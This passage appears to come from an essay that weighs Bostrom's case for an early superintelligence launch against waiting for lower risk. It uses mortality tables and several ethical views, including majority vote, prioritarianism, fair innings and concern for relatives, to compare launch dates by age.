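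| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Fall in launch risk that a one-year pause must bring | Best launch date for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0.06 points | In 23 years |
| 40 | 0.22% | 0.18 points | In 15 years |
| 60 | 0.88% | 0.7 points | In 6 years |
| 80 | 4.6% | 3.9 points | Now |

The 20-year-old gains from almost any reduction in risk. If she also counts the year she lives during the pause, she gains even if the risk doesn't fall at all. Her death rate is already as low as Bostrom expects everyone's to be after a launch, so she loses nothing by putting off the launch and the risk that comes with it.

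If the risk falls by 10% a year, it drops by two points in the first year, which is enough to make a one-year pause worthwhile for nearly everyone under about 74. Health matters as well as age. A 40-year-old with cancer who has an even chance of dying within the year can't gain from any pause, because the launch risk would have to fall by 80 points to offset that chance.

These figures assume that rejuvenation works equally well at every age and begins on launch day. If it couldn't help people over 75, an 80-year-old would have no reason to want a launch. If it could stop aging but not reverse it, a year's delay would leave everyone permanently a year older. A 40-year-old would then lose life expectancy unless the delay cut the risk by nearly five percentage points, and an 80-year-old would lose it unless the cut was nearly eight, so the young would want an early launch too.

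If the cures came 15 years after the launch, a person's reason to hurry would depend on her death rate 15 years from now. A 65-year-old would then gain from waiting a year only if the wait cut the risk by at least 3.9 points, the same fall that an 80-year-old needs in the table. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the 20-, 40- and 60-year-olds would gain from waiting a year even if the risk stayed the same, while the 80-year-old would need it to fall by about two points.

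### Most people can gain while the total falls

Most people alive are young. The United Nations puts the median age in 2026 at 31.1, according to Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. About 61% of people are under 40, and only 2% are 80 or older.

If the one-year pause lowered the launch risk from 20% to 19.7% and American death rates applied everywhere, nearly everyone under about 50, almost three-quarters of the world's population, would gain. A 20-year-old's life expectancy would rise by about four years, but an 80-year-old's would fall by about 47. Because some of the losses would be so much larger than the gains, average life expectancy would fall by a little over a year, a total loss of about ten billion years of life. The pause would therefore be in most people's own interest but fail the test that Bostrom's models apply.

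The best launch date therefore depends on how we combine people's interests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the sum of everyone's expected life-years is highest with a launch in about ten years.

A majority vote would favor a later date. The median person, aged 31, should want a launch in about 19 years, and if everyone voted in their own interest, a majority would prefer that date to any other. If only adults voted, the median voter would be about 42 and the launch would come in about 14 years. Higher death rates in poor countries would bring these dates forward somewhat. The solid majority that Häggström wants before anyone launches might therefore be hard to win until years after the date with the highest total.

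The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed a third method, which compares individual claims in pairs and picks the option whose strongest objection is weakest. Here it favors launching now. Someone certain to die within the year would lose an 80% chance of a very long life if governments paused. Even a pause that removed all the danger would raise a healthy 20-year-old's chance of such a life by only 20 percentage points. By the same reasoning, we should launch immediately at any risk below 50%, however many people would gain from waiting.

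It seems wrong to let a few dying people settle the matter for eight billion others. Their claim is also weaker in practice than in the model, because new medicines would take years to reach them and most would die first. The comparison also changes if we look at what people lose instead of their chances beforehand. A 20-year-old killed in a failed AI launch loses about sixty ordinary years as well as the long life she might have had, while a dying patient who misses the cure loses only the long life.

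Counting how many people gain and how many lose treats one person's gain of four years as equal to another's loss of 47, so a majority could impose heavy losses on a minority in exchange for small gains. This count is a poor measure of what is good for people overall, though a vote may still be the fairest way to decide whether to expose everyone to the danger. Adding up the gains and losses accounts for their size, but it ignores who bears the losses and how well their lives have gone so far.

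### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that it favors an earlier launch than adding up everyone's benefits equally does. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for better odds.

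Giving older people's interests extra weight has a fairly small effect unless the weight is extreme. With American death rates and a 20% launch risk, a one-year pause must lower the risk by just under half a percentage point to leave the average person's chances unchanged. Counting everyone over 60 twice raises the required reduction to about 0.7 points. If the pause lowered the risk by two points, the interests of people aged 75 and over would have to count about 13 times as much as everyone else's before the pause did more harm than good.

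Poor people are also younger on average, which might give them a reason to want a later launch. In PRB's *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet*, 41% of people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 15, while 22% of those in Southern Europe are 65 or older. Bostrom replies that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He says the gap is considerably smaller for the average number of years people have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

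People in the poorest countries probably have more years left on average than people in the richest, because they are younger. By Visic's figures, the median African is about 19 and the median European about 43. At American death rates, a 43-year-old has about 38 years left. A 19-year-old African would have fewer only if she could expect to die before about 57, and life expectancy at birth in Africa is already above 60. Bostrom's further argument, that people in the poorest countries have less time to wait, therefore looks mistaken. They still have reasons to want an early launch, since they are more likely to die at any given age and their lives are often harder.

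### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom also asks how the length of a person's life affects how well off she is. He considers four answers.

| Measure | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old | Earlier |
| Years already had | The young | Later |
| Total years | People who will die youngest | Earlier in rich countries, in Bostrom's view |
| A "full cup" at about 70 | People who may not reach 70 | Much later |

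Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived for less time. Their claims seem equal, and if either has the stronger claim, it is the 20-year-old, who has fewer years left.

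The example shows that being younger isn't enough to give someone a stronger claim. But both patients would die at the same age without the treatment, so neither faces a shorter life. If a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would both die this year, and one dose would give either of them 20 more years, most people would give it to the 20-year-old. The third measure, total years, fits both cases.

It is less clear that the total-years measure favors an early launch. Bostrom expects people in rich countries who are now around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. But at 2024 death rates, an American aged 20 can expect to live to nearly 80, and one aged 80 can expect to live to 89. Medical progress would have to add about ten years to the younger person's life before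 the older one counted as worse off. Olshansky and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990, so the young may well have the shorter lives. In that case, the measure would favor a later launch.

Bostrom's argument is stronger if longevity medicine will have a breakthrough even without superintelligence. Suppose the breakthrough comes in 30 years and lets people live to 200. Anyone who dies before then has a far shorter life than anyone who lives to see it. Prioritarians who judge how well off people are by their total years of life should then give extra weight to people with less than 30 years left, and an earlier launch of superintelligence might save them.

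### Whether seventy years are enough

On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer makes a person little better off. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has defended a similar view. According to BioEdge's *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he believes that "living too long is a loss" because health, strength and alertness decline. A commenter in *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, on the forum LessWrong, claims that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept the chance to live for 200 or 1,000 years, since societies give the goal no priority. This is one person's impression, and societies may neglect the goal because few people think it possible.

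The commenter also asks how the choice would change if significant life extension had almost no value. We can estimate this from the American life table by counting only years lived before 70. A 20-year-old can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before she would turn 70. A successful launch would raise this to about 49, which would justify a launch risk of at most 4% for her, compared with never launching. The limit is about 5.5% for a 40-year-old and 5% for a 60-year-old, and an 80-year-old has nothing to gain or lose by this measure. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limits for the three younger people would rise to just over 50%.

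Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses old age with the troubles that now come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and poor prospects. If superintelligence restored people's health and let their friends live on too, an 80-year-old would have as much reason to want another decade as a 30-year-old. This is a good reply to Emanuel, who objects to living on in decline.

Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that people value life even in old age. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

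The study counts against the idea that life after 80 has little value. But it also suggests that many old people wouldn't take a large risk of death for better health. A month is about 8% of a year, and someone who would give up no more than that for excellent health should refuse a 20% risk of death unless she might also live much longer.

### The case for a fair innings

Bostrom distinguishes the full cup from the "fair innings" view, which he traces to Harris (1985) and Williams (1997). Its supporters hold that people who die before a normal lifespan miss their fair share of life, and that scarce resources should go first to those who would otherwise miss it. They can agree that an 80-year-old would greatly enjoy another century and still think her claim to it is weaker than a young person's claim to an ordinary life.

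The view that the young should have priority is hard to dismiss, even if AI could restore an 80-year-old's health. She has already had the chance to grow up, work, love and raise children. A 20-year-old killed by a premature launch would lose most of these chances so that older people could have a second lifetime. Giving the young priority also needn't be unfair to the old, because the same rule would have favored today's 80-year-olds when they were young.

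A fair-innings supporter, who cares mainly about everyone reaching 70, needn't oppose superintelligence forever, because people also die before 70 without it. At current death rates, only about 79% of American 20-year-olds will reach that age. Launching immediately with a 20% risk would give a 20-year-old a 77% chance, almost as good as never launching. But if the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting ten years would raise her chance to about 90%. A fair-innings supporter should strongly favor a pause of that length over launching now.

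Bostrom raises a difficulty for this view. If it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen too, and people who died at 80 just before the cure would look like victims. A defender can answer that nobody yet lives to 500, so we should judge the launch by how long people can normally expect to live when the decision is made. That answer is reasonable while the cures are uncertain. It becomes weaker once superintelligence exists and doctors know they can rejuvenate people, because an 80-year-old who dies waiting would then miss something nearly everyone younger will soon have.

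### Grandchildren and grandparents

Concern for grandchildren favors waiting, while concern for grandparents favors an early launch. Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. He adds that giving priority to the old would slightly favor delay in this respect, because most of the people they care about are younger than they are.

Relatives' concerns for each other don't always cancel, because one may have much more at stake. If a one-year pause lowers the launch risk from 20% to 19.7%, an 80-year-old's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch falls by 3.4 percentage points, while her 20-year-old granddaughter's rises by about 0.24. The grandmother would need 14 such grandchildren, and would have to care about each as much as herself, to favor the pause. The granddaughter would oppose the pause if she cared about her grandmother's survival even a tenth as much as her own.

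If the pause lowered the risk by two points instead, the grandmother would lose about 1.8 points and the granddaughter would gain about 1.9. A grandmother who cared about her granddaughter as much as herself would then narrowly favor the pause. In both cases, love for a relative moves a person toward the option that is better for the two of them together. If everyone cared equally about everyone, they would all choose the date that gives the most life-years in total. Concern for relatives therefore brings the result of a majority vote closer to that date. But it can't make the two match, because most people care much more about their families than about strangers, and many young people have no grandparents left.

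If a planner adds this concern to the total, people with large and loving families count for more than people who have nobody, though a lonely person loses just as much by dying. It seems better to use the concern to predict how people would vote.

Age alone is a poor predictor of how people would answer a poll. Bostrom points out that groups may also disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be after its launch, that people can misjudge their own interests, and that some may change their answers to seem respectable. An 80-year-old who opposes an early launch may be thinking of her grandchildren, or she may not believe that anyone can make her young again.
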